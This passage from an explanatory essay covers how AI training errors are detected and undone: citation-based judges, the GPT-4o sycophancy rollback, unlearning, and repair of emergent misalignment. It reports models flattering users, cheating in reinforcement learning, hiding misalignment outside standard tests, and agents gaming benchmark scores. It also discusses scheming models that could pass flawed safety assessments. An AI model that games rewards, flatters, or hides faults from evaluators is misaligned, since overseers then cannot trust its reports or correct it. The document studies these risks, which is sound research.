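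RLHS shares an important feature with replication, because the person who checks a claim can see a result instead of relying on the author's description. But the result is simulated, so it lacks the real-world observation that makes a replication informative when nobody knows the answer.

### A judge that learned from citations

Another way to predict the scientific community's verdict is to learn from its past behaviour. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to predict which of two papers had received more citations. From 2.1 million papers published through 2024, they made 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, because some fields cite more than others and older papers have had more time to collect citations.

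The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons about them and picks one. In training, it receives a reward of 1 if that paper had more citations and 0 otherwise. The tests presented each pair twice, once in each order, and counted it as correct only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would get about 25% of the pairs correct.

The 30-billion-parameter version passed 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, a much more general model without this training, passed 81.6%, a difference that could be chance. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs, the trained judge passed 83.1%. It also improved on pairs whose papers were linked to the same academic or covered similar topics, so it had learned more than which authors and subjects are popular.

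These results show that titles and abstracts contain a good deal of information about later citations. But papers from 2025 had little time to collect citations, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few at first. They define a paper's impact as the citations it can expect over its whole future, while the labels count only those it has received so far. The label is therefore an early proxy for a later result, like the test scores in the surrogate index.

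The judge scored even higher on a test that involved no delayed verdict. On 611 pairs of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it picked the one with the higher review score 88.5% of the time. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the citation test used different pairs, but the result suggests that much of what the judge learned from citations also appeals to referees. A reward based on the judge may therefore reflect a paper's first reception more than the outcome of later scrutiny.

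Citations are also a poor guide to whether a claim is true. The earlier studies of replication showed that papers that fail to replicate can attract more citations than papers that succeed. A judge trained on citations could correctly predict that the supplement paper will be widely cited, and reward the confident analysis for that reason. With more data, the judge would predict citations more accurately, but it still wouldn't be predicting whether the claim is true.

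Tong and colleagues then used a judge to train a second model, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. They used the smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, which had passed 77.3% of the main test. For each paper, the model writes a group of G ideas, and the judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

reward = wins / (G − 1).

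Eight ideas require 28 comparisons, and an idea that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. The reward depends on the other ideas in the group, so if all eight are bad, the least bad one still gets a high score.

Three other language models evaluated the two trained models by voting on whether the trained or untrained version's idea had more potential impact. The larger trained model, with 30 billion parameters, won 81.5% of these comparisons on papers from the training period and 83.0% on later ones. It won an average of 54.2% against three leading language models, up from 30.3% before training.

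A comparison in the same experiment makes the improvement harder to interpret. Tong and colleagues also used the 4-billion-parameter judge as the reward before it was trained on citations, and the resulting model won 73.0% of contests on papers from the training period and 70.5% on later ones. Since an even contest would give 50%, most of the improvement appeared without any training on citations. The citation data added something, but the result also suggests that language models tend to rate the same outputs highly, so training a model to score well with one raises its scores with others.

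As Tong and colleagues acknowledge, nobody carried out the ideas, so the experiment measured only how promising they looked to language models. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such judgments do not always predict the quality of the finished research. The citation judge partly captures a field's collective interest, which is broader than one referee's opinion, but it leaves out the replications and failed attempts at reuse that can show an interesting claim to be false.

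### Work written to please the predictor

A predictor that is accurate on past papers can also become inaccurate as soon as a policy trains against it. Suppose 60% of past papers in a field include a careful section on limitations. Of these, 60% replicate, compared with 35% of the others, so 50% replicate overall. A predictor that has learned this scores papers with such a section at 0.60 and the rest at 0.35.

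The policy starts out writing papers with the same mixture. It soon learns to add a limitations section to every paper, because this is an easy way to raise its score. The predicted replication rate rises from 50% to 60%, but if the studies themselves have not changed, the real rate is still 50%. In past papers, a limitations section was a sign of a careful author, but the policy can add one without taking care over the study.

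The relation between early signs and outcomes in human papers no longer holds for the policy's papers, so the surrogate index's comparability assumption fails. The same overoptimisation affects other reward models, including the static judge in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. Tong and colleagues tested their judge on human papers, so their test does not show how accurate it was on the ideas it had helped to shape.

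Later evidence can make a predictor harder to fool. Fan and colleagues propose a method in which a teacher uses such evidence to help a student learn to judge research proposals without it. The student follows a written guide to score each proposal for qualities such as novelty and importance, using only the information available when the proposal was made. Software compares these scores with reference scores based partly on later evidence and selects the cases where they differ most. The teacher then uses the later evidence to revise the guide. For example, if proposals earned high novelty scores through claims that later turned out to be unsupported, the teacher might revise the guide to require stronger evidence for such claims.

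The system accepts a revision only if it leaks no future results and improves scores on proposals set aside for testing. Fan and colleagues report that the procedure improved judgments at the proposal stage. It uses later evidence to change the standard of judgment and not just one verdict, which the other methods in this section largely do not do. But the standard improves only where the results of earlier research are already known, and the reference scores themselves depend partly on judgments about what counts as novel or important.

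### Errors that nobody has thought of

Prediction and simulation both miss some errors because nobody yet knows they are possible. Suppose the supplement interferes with a common heart drug, and no one has studied the combination. Patients in the larger trial who take both would fall ill, and the doctors would notice even though they had not been looking for the interaction. A simulated trial would include it only if the simulator's training data contained some hint of it. Otherwise, running the simulation more times would make the estimate more precise without revealing the interaction.

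The faulty KL formula is a real example of a similar blind spot. A forecaster asked in 2020 whether the formula would survive scrutiny would have had good reason to say yes, because it came from a respected group and the derivation looked sound.

A developer can estimate how far such errors have distorted the predictions by trying to replicate a random sample of the policy's claims. If the predicted replication rate is 70% and only 45 out of 100 claims replicate, the predictor is overestimating by about 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. The sample has to be random because replicating only the most surprising claims would give a misleading rate for the rest. It also has to come from the current policy, since the predictor may have been accurate on earlier work. These replications take as long as any others, and the developer may make thousands of updates using the wrong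 predictions in the meantime.

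## Undoing an update that turned out wrong

By the time replications show that a reward was wrong, thousands of faulty updates have already shaped the model. Correcting the labels or the judge will improve the next model. But people are using the current one, so the developer also has to change what that model has learned.

### Why an update has no entry to delete

A journal can retract one paper without changing the others because each is a separate document. What a model learned from each update isn't stored separately. Every update makes small changes to the same weights, and the next update starts from the changed weights.

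A developer who had logged every change could subtract the faulty one from the latest weights. This would give the right model only if the later updates would have been the same without the faulty one. They would have been different, because the training algorithm computes each gradient from the weights at that step. In reinforcement learning, the policy at that step also generates the outputs it is trained on.

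The earlier two-answer policy shows how much this matters. Its confident supplement analysis scores 1.1 points higher than its cautious one. Suppose the policy initially gives the confident analysis 5% of the time, a faulty batch of data raises this to 12.5%, and 900 average updates follow at the same learning rate as before.

| History | How often the policy gives the confident analysis |
|---|---|
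| No faulty batch | 9% |
| Faulty batch | 45% |
| Faulty batch, with its original change subtracted at the end | 23% |

The policy learns by comparing the two analyses, so it learns slowly when it rarely writes one of them. The faulty batch made it write the confident analysis more often, and each later update moved it further in that direction. Subtracting the original change does not remove this extra movement. In other cases, later training shrinks the effect of a mistake, and subtracting the whole change would overcorrect.

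Developers have four more practical remedies.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it can leave | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Every update since the checkpoint | Earlier errors, and the fault in the reward | Good updates disappear too |
| Retraining without the bad data | Everything learned from the deleted data | Anything learned from bad data that nobody found | A new training run |
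| Further training | Much of the bad behaviour | The same behaviour in situations unlike the new data | Good data and a short training run |
| Unlearning | The model's ability to produce the targeted content when asked | Traces that later training can revive | A short training run and possible damage to other abilities |

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

The rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is well documented, because OpenAI published two accounts of it. In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

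OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen even if the primary signal itself doesn't change. Suppose it scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 0.8 points ahead. The honest answer leads by 0.1 if the ratings count half as much as the primary signal, but the flattering answer leads by 0.3 if they count equally.

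OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The shopping chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained had a similar problem, since its customers were happy until they saw what they had bought.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and tried the new version on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it relied on much the same kind of approval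 as the new reward signal.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored the old weights, so it removed the update's effects on the model without anyone having to work out which change had caused them. It presumably also removed any improvements the update had made. It did not fix the training process or undo the advice users had already received. In its first account, OpenAI said it was still testing changes to how it collects and weighs feedback. The old version may have had the same fault, since people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for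 some time.

This fault became obvious within days, while the previous version was still a good product. The supplement error takes six years to become apparent. By then, a developer doing 90-day training runs back to back would have finished 24 of them, and rolling back to a model from before the error would discard all the progress since.

Rollback can be much easier within a single training run. Researchers have studied this in cases of emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in only two of 12 open-source models, and that models mastered the narrow task before they began to misbehave more widely. In most cases, stopping at an earlier checkpoint avoided the misbehaviour and kept over 90% of the model's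 performance on the task. But the developer has to measure the misbehaviour during training to know which checkpoint to keep.

### Retraining without the bad data

If someone asks a company to delete their personal data, the ideal result is the model the company would have trained without that data. Privacy researchers therefore treat retraining from scratch as the standard that faster methods should match. This standard works because the request identifies exactly what to delete.

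Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, point out that a developer who discovers bad training data will rarely find all of it. They define corrective unlearning as removing the harm that bad data has done to a trained model when the developer has identified only part of that data. The difficulty depends on

α = bad examples identified / all bad examples.

They tested this on image classifiers. In one experiment, they added a small white patch to some training images and gave those images a false label, so the classifier learned to give that label to any image with the patch. In the other, they swapped the labels on half of the images in each of two classes, such as cats and dogs.

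Retraining without the identified images did not remove the harm, even when 80% of the bad images had been identified (α = 0.8) and only 1% of the training data was bad. For example, if 500 of 50,000 images have the patch and the developer finds 400, the remaining 100 are enough to teach the new model much of the same false rule. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats the assessment that existing methods degrade rapidly once α falls below 0.8.

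Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most to the identified bad examples, did better than retraining in the patch experiment. It removed the patch's effect at α = 0.1, but left the model noticeably less accurate overall. It also failed completely on the swapped labels, which are more like the mistakes of human raters.

For preference labels, α may be far below any of these values. In the dataset that Min and colleagues examined, checking the 100 most suspect labels found only about 2% of the probable errors, so α was about 0.02.

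Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, tested the same problem in a language model with 14 billion parameters. The training data contained 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and as many ordinary chats. Epifano either deleted a random share of the bad answers or replaced them with correct answers to the same questions, then trained the model and asked it 56 unrelated questions, 20 times each. Another language model classified each coherent answer as misaligned or not. When the training data was left unchanged, 28.5% of the coherent answers were classified as misaligned.

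| Share of bad answers changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad answers barely helped, because more than 3,400 similar ones remained. Correcting them helped much more. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers without correcting them left the rate at 29.6%, so the benefit probably came from the correct content rather than the new wording. Epifano found the same pattern with a second model, financial advice, and examples of cheating on tests. In the cheating experiment, deleting a quarter of the bad examples left the model's cheating score almost unchanged, while replacing them with honest solutions lowered it by 21 points out of 100.

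The results come from three training runs per condition, and the difference at 10% could be due to chance. Bad advice also made up half of the training data, much more than most developers would have. Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer who has found only some of the bad labels should correct them before retraining rather than just leave them out.

### Further training can work quickly

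Further training leaves the old updates in place and adds new ones that counteract them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides some of the best evidence that this can work. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code until it misbehaved on unrelated questions, then trained it on secure code. After 35 updates on about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training it on correct health advice instead left a score of 0.5%.

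*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a broader test that paired 12 sources of misalignment with 12 sets of good data. Misalignment was low after further training on most of these sets, whatever its source.

Epifano also trained the misaligned medical model for 107 more updates, using the same 1,712 corrections as in the 25% row of the table. The share of misaligned answers fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. Training instead on correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%, and training on ordinary chats of similar length lowered it to 14.9%. A developer can therefore repair this kind of damage without knowing which examples caused it, while deletion and relabelling both require knowing that.

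The same corrections had left 19.5% of answers misaligned when Epifano mixed them in from the start. That training included bad advice throughout, whereas the repair used only good answers at the end. The order of the training data therefore seems to matter a great deal. But if recent data has this much influence, the next round of bad data could undo the repair.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this by training a model on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. In their first test, the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. About 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to repair the model, and the second round of risky advice did not make it misbehave. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the quick repair largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. This objection applies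 less to Epifano's experiment, where the corrections were close in length to the answers they replaced.

Some effects of the original training also remained. In the GPT-4o experiment, not every kind of misbehaviour had returned to its starting level after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different subject may mainly suppress the broader misbehaviour, while training on the original subject reverses more of what the model learned. They warn that their result applies to this specific kind of misalignment and does not mean light training can fix every fault.

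### When the fault is only out of sight

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for faults that the usual tests miss. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The repaired model almost never gave a misaligned answer to standard questions. They then asked the same questions but told it to write each answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the original coding tasks. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 0.41%, compared with zero for a model not trained on the insecure code.

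That rate is low, and the chat training had removed most of the problem. The gap was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad data from the start. When 20% of the data was insecure code, under 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the Python instruction raised this to 22.3%. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

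A developer who checked these models with the standard questions would conclude that they were fine. Dubiński and colleagues cite a similar result from a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The model in that study had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. Later safety training corrected its behaviour in chats, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model carries out a series of actions by itself.

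The two sets of results are compatible. Further training can quickly correct behaviour in situations like those it covers, and often in others, but the fault may remain in situations that resemble the original bad data. After training on cautious analyses of diet studies, the supplement model might still write confident ones when a prompt resembles those the mistaken raters saw. To check for this, the developer needs to know where the fault came from, which a record of past judgments would help to show.

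### Whether unlearning removes anything

Unlearning also continues training, but aims to make the model forget particular content. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses an ordinary training step so that the unwanted text becomes less likely. Researchers usually also try to preserve the model's other abilities.

Papers on unlearning disagree about whether the content is gone afterwards or only hidden, partly because they disagree about what counts as gone. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can bring it out without changing the weights, and as erased if none can. By that test, two well-known unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, erase knowledge. The paper also describes a way to detect knowledge that a model does not reveal. After unlearning, the reading fell to the level for things the model had never known.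 According to the paper, though, light further training can bring some of the knowledge back.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reaches a different conclusion, that unlearning may suppress knowledge more than remove it. Its test adds a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal signals while it answers. The researchers built the vector without using the specific facts that the model had supposedly forgotten, so the vector could not supply the answers itself. Adding it still recovered some of those facts, while adding random numbers recovered far fewer.

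Forgotten content can also return by accident. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models that had stopped producing the targeted facts produced them again after training on harmless text. Text with similar sentence structure restored the facts more effectively than text on the same topic. One unlearning method, SCRUB, suppressed the facts sooner than two others but was much easier to reverse, so a developer who compared the methods right after unlearning could have chosen the least durable one.

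If a company has finished training a model and controls who can change it, it may be enough that prompting can't recover the fault. If the company is still training the model, it needs a stronger test, because the next update might bring the fault back. These experiments also mostly concern facts. A habit such as trusting a confident tone is harder to target because no particular text contains it, and the examples that taught it may also have taught the model to write clearly.

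### Retracted papers in trained models

A developer with a checkpoint saved before a faulty update can roll the model back to it, which removes that update and every later one. Science has no equivalent, because a retraction marks a paper but does not undo the studies that relied on it, the reviews that summarised it or the treatments that doctors chose because of it.

But a trained model can also preserve claims from papers that journals have already retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three language models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The papers had attracted unusual public attention, and all were retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models had no web access.

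| Model | Retracted papers it described as not retracted |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 88% |

All three models were wrong about the same 125 papers, so asking a second model would rarely have corrected the first. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, its explanation was often wrong. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, but the journal's notice described problems with the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

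The models had learned something about retractions, because they very rarely labelled a sound paper as retracted. When Thelwall gave them only titles and abstracts from eight journals, they did so in 28 of almost 49,000 answers. They may also have learned more than these answers show, since they often replied that the text provided did not mention a retraction, which suggests that they had checked the abstract rather than what they had learned. A different prompt might therefore get better results. But an earlier study by Thelwall and others (2025), which supplied the list of papers, suggested that models without web access might never take a paper's retraction into account when asked a relevant question about it.

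The models also could not tell from the papers themselves which ones deserved retraction. When Thelwall asked whether published articles contained clear errors of method, all three models reported such errors in most of the articles, and Gemma did so in nearly all. Some of the errors Thelwall checked were real but trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and others did not exist.

A retraction notice adds a document to the training data, alongside the original paper and everything written while people still believed it. A developer could remove the retracted papers before training the next model, because lists of them exist. Finding every review, news story and web page that repeats their claims would be much harder. Goel and colleagues describe this problem, and here α is probably well below 0.8.

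Current chatbots can often search the web, so they can find a retraction notice they didn't learn about in training. This protects the user as long as the model checks. But searching does not change the model's weights, so it may repeat the withdrawn claim the next time it answers without searching.

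## When late correction is good enough

A chatbot that repeats a withdrawn claim about superconductors will mislead some readers but probably won't hurt anyone. Repeating a withdrawn claim about a drug might hurt someone. People are often right to act on judgments that later turn out to be wrong, because checking everything in advance would be a greater burden than the mistakes.

A one-time judgment is tolerable when

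- the error eventually shows itself,
- people can bear or reverse the harm it does before then, and
- the correction arrives before others rely heavily on the result.

The mistaken supplement paper does fairly well by this standard. A larger trial exposes the error, and customers who bought a useless but harmless product lose only some money. But the correction comes too late for any laboratories that spent the six years on follow-up studies, because much of that work is wasted.

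### A coding assistant, a paper and a safety assessment

Suppose a coding assistant writes a function that gives the wrong total on an invoice. A test fails or a customer complains, the programmer restores the previous version, and the assistant's developer can penalise the mistake in the next training cycle, which at Cursor takes about five hours. Most of the assistant's errors are probably like this. But a security hole may cause no trouble for years, and by the time an attacker finds it, programmers may have copied the flawed code into other programs. And if the assistant runs a command that deletes a customer's only copy of its records, everyone notices immediately but nobody can reverse it.

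An AI-written empirical paper is harder to classify. If its data and code are online, a reader may find a coding mistake within days, but a chance result comes to light only if somebody collects new data, and for most papers nobody does. Researchers lose some time if the mistake only prompts more studies, but if doctors change a treatment because of it, patients may suffer harm that no retraction can reverse. Readers can protect themselves by waiting for a second study, but that becomes harder as papers multiply. *PaperRepro* (2026) points out that AI has sped up the writing of papers and so increased the burden of checking them.

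Suppose a developer uses its current model to help assess whether a more capable successor is safe to deploy. If the successor's worst fault is that it flatters users, the developer can return to the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If the successor has a hidden aim and enough ability to pursue it, the developer may discover its mistake only after the harm is irreversible. The developer also relies on the assessment immediately, because it uses the assessment to decide whether to release the successor.

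Griffin, who works on alignment at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. A new drug can be tested safely in a petri dish, but the results may not predict what it does in a patient, and testing it in a patient may kill them. A developer training a model to make money can move gradually from a virtual trading wallet to a real one. The most direct test of superintelligence alignment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and observe the catastrophe. Griffin thinks automated alignment research may depend on finding tasks whose feedback is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

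### When no single decision matters much

*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) explains when continued training can repair mistakes. A situation is low-stakes if getting a few decisions wrong would do very little harm. The system's average behaviour is what matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. AI systems must also be unable to corrupt their training or seize resources quickly. If they start to behave badly, developers keep retraining them, and their behaviour changes before anything irreversible happens.

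Christiano expresses this as a limit on how much worse the system does than an aligned one over T steps:

total loss ≤ constant × ρ × k × √T.

Here ρ is the most damage one step's decision can do, and k is the number of steps before new data affects the model. Their product, ρk, is the most damage the system can do before retraining takes effect.

Christiano first splits the total loss into steps. Each step's share is the difference in loss between the system's actual decision and an aligned model's decision, assuming the system behaves well from then on. A standard result about gradient descent then limits the total if the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped). A neural network's loss function isn't convex, so Christiano has no proof for that case, but he expects a similar limit to hold.

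As a rough illustration, suppose each day is one step, the constant is 1, and retraining takes a day. The limit after 400 days is then 20 times the worst possible daily damage, or 5% of the worst possible total for that period. After 10,000 days it is 1%. The limit keeps growing, but it becomes a smaller share of the worst possible total.

This calculation assumes that the developer can immediately work out the value of each decision. Christiano acknowledges that feedback on some decisions will not arrive for years, and settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation. If k includes a two-year wait for feedback, the limit after 400 days is far above the worst possible damage, so it guarantees nothing, and this would remain true for about 1,460 years. A sharper analysis would shorten that period, but no analysis could help in the first two years, before any feedback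 arrives.

Low stakes also don't ensure that anyone notices an error. Christiano uses the low-stakes setting to separate finding a good training objective from other problems. Retraining corrects only what the objective can measure, so if the raters still trust a confident tone, each new round of training will teach the model to use one. Christiano warns that even if safeguards slowed every large change, matters could get worse in "a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understood.

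A coding assistant with good backups is close to the low-stakes setting, but the decision to deploy a much more capable model is outside it because one mistake may matter more than all the others combined.

### The case that alignment must get it right the first time

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of models helps assess the safety of the next. The assessment estimates the probability that the new model is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that even if the models doing the research are not scheming, the plan could still fail because of honest mistakes.

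Bowkis and colleagues accept that scientists have often judged badly and that science has progressed anyway. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. They abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Believing in the aether did little harm, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that models have to do this kind of research well the first time, including the parts that people judge badly.

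They also expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training against human approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss, and models may also make mistakes no person would think to look for. For example, a research agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, revealing to the model being tested what the experiment measures. Some arguments may depend on concepts that people cannot follow. Models can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

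Combining many results can create another problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. As an invented example, suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and that a safe model always gives a reassuring result while a scheming one does so half the time. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every model gives reassuring results. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and further papers that depend on the same theory will barely reduce it.

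The argument is strongest for models that could do irreversible harm. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that developers can test alignment methods on weaker models, where misbehaviour is less dangerous and often easy to catch. So alignment researchers can get some feedback safely, and the dispute is about how much of it will still apply to models more capable than people.

### Where human evaluation has worked

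*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they check whether a number has improved, such as a model's error in predicting text. For what Carlsmith calls normal science, they rely on experiments or proofs, and have a fairly good record of recognising progress. For conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and their record is much weaker. The category depends on what evidence is available, not on how much thought the work requires. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions.

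The difference probably has as much to do with settling arguments as with having good ideas. Some physicists may have seen early on that the aether was a mistake, but they couldn't convince their colleagues. Experiments let people with good judgment collect increasingly direct evidence until the others give in, so scientists can eventually abandon a bad idea. In philosophy, a bad idea can last indefinitely, and its supporters can gain senior posts and hire people who agree with them.

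Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and repeat experiments at computer speed. They can also test whether a model's good work extends to problems that people cannot judge. For example, they might train it on physics problems of difficulty 1, then test it at difficulty 2, where they can still check the answers, before relying on it at difficulty 3. But a safety assessment also has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, which Carlsmith regards as partly conceptual work. He also points out that a developer can try again after a failed training run, but might not get a second attempt after relying on a flawed safety assessment.

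Carlsmith also considers an argument much like Leike's, that if people could solve alignment by themselves, they must be able to recognise good alignment research. He replies that when people judge a colleague's work, they usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to do it well. They may not have that assurance about a model trained to win their approval, so they would need to check its work more closely.

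*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* illustrates what automated alignment research can do when a test is available. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. For each fault, five agents proposed methods, trained a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and received scores on several benchmarks. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also reduced the fault on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues present the work as comparatively safe to automate because success is measured by a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person.

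Of the 1,601 methods the agents tried, 39 involved cheating. In 26 of those, the agent ran the same method again in the hope of a higher score, much like a researcher who measures twenty aspects of memory and reports the best result. None of the 39 became a reported method. As a side effect, all ten reported methods lowered scores on a test of following instructions, by up to 12 points, but the test was too small for the automatic check to reject them.

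Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents cannot improve a score on a fault for which nobody has built a benchmark. They also expect some serious faults to appear only when a model works alone for days, and expect developers to need many long runs to observe them. The study therefore supports relying on later correction for known faults that show up quickly, but the case that Bowkis and colleagues consider dangerous is a fault that nobody has measured.

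### Doing decades of checking in weeks

AI could make correction much faster. If models can do research, they can also check it, and thousands of them working around the clock might finish in weeks checks that have taken scientists decades. The speedup depends on what makes a check slow.

Some checks are slow because they take a lot of skilled labour. *PaperRepro* gives the example of 347 researchers who worked to reproduce the results of 110 social-science papers. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) points out that checking benefits everyone, but the person who does it has to do the work and may find the result hard to publish. Career incentives don't affect a program, and once it can check one paper, it can apply the same procedure to thousands.

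In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of labour on 54 papers. They gave two AI agents the original data and code, removed anything that identified the paper, and asked them to reproduce 221 results. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, was right 93.4% of the time, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, 62.1%. Claude Code got every result right for 78% of the papers. In 2024 the best agent scored 19% on the hardest level of a similar benchmark. The new test was easier than auditing the literature, because people had already confirmed that nearly all the results were reproducible.

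For ten of the tasks, necessary data or code was missing, so the right answer was that the result was not reproducible. Both agents always recognised this when they did not have the paper. When Alizadeh and colleagues supplied it, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the published number. Telling the agents to look for defensible analyses that came closest to the published results lowered Codex's accuracy to 60%. The exact percentages are uncertain with only ten such tasks, but a journal that asks an agent for an independent check may get a confirmation without any reanalysis.

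*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) raises a similar concern about language models that reanalyse published data. A model's result may be close to the original because the model followed the paper too closely, and an independent human analyst might have reached a different result.

Faster checking can also make human judgment the bottleneck. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an automated system checked 20 published studies that used SEER, a US cancer registry. It reproduced 77.4% of their individual claims, then tested whether 579 findings depended on debatable choices in the analysis, and flagged 55 of them. Experts examined ten of the flagged findings and found one that might have a serious problem. They didn't have to read the 524 unflagged findings, but someone still had to decide which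 warnings mattered. In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), Thareja, Ruth and colleagues found that AI help cut the effort of reproducing three computational studies by a factor of roughly four to six. The AI still needed human guidance when the original researchers hadn't made the order of the analysis clear.

All these systems worked with existing data or computer experiments. Other checks are slow because they have to wait for effects to appear in the real world. Suppose that, of the six years before the supplement was refuted, two went on planning, paperwork and analysis, and four on giving people the supplement and waiting. If AI did the office work 100 times as fast, that part would take about a week, but the trial would still take four years. A funder could test ten supplements at once in separate trials, but none of the results would arrive any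 sooner.

AI research is better placed than medicine to correct errors quickly, because many of its experiments need only computers. A developer could repeat a training experiment hundreds of times in a month and find errors that would otherwise have survived for years. But some experiments need long or expensive training runs, and adding more agents won't let a developer observe in advance how people will use a model over the next five years. More agents can find more of the mistakes in the available experiments, including mistakes in how people interpreted them, but they still have no safe way to test directly what the most dangerous models will do once those models have the opportunity to cause serious harm.

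### A thousand copies of one checker

A developer could run a thousand copies of one model in an afternoon, but the copies might all miss the same error because they share the same weights. Using several different models should help, but less than one might expect.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten language models made the same mistakes when judging answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

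effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)c),

where n is the number of judges and c is the average correlation. Ten judges are worth about 3.5. A thousand judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five, since the result can never exceed 1/c.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a higher average correlation, 0.39, so its nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Someone who trusted only unanimous verdicts would still have accepted those 51 mistakes.

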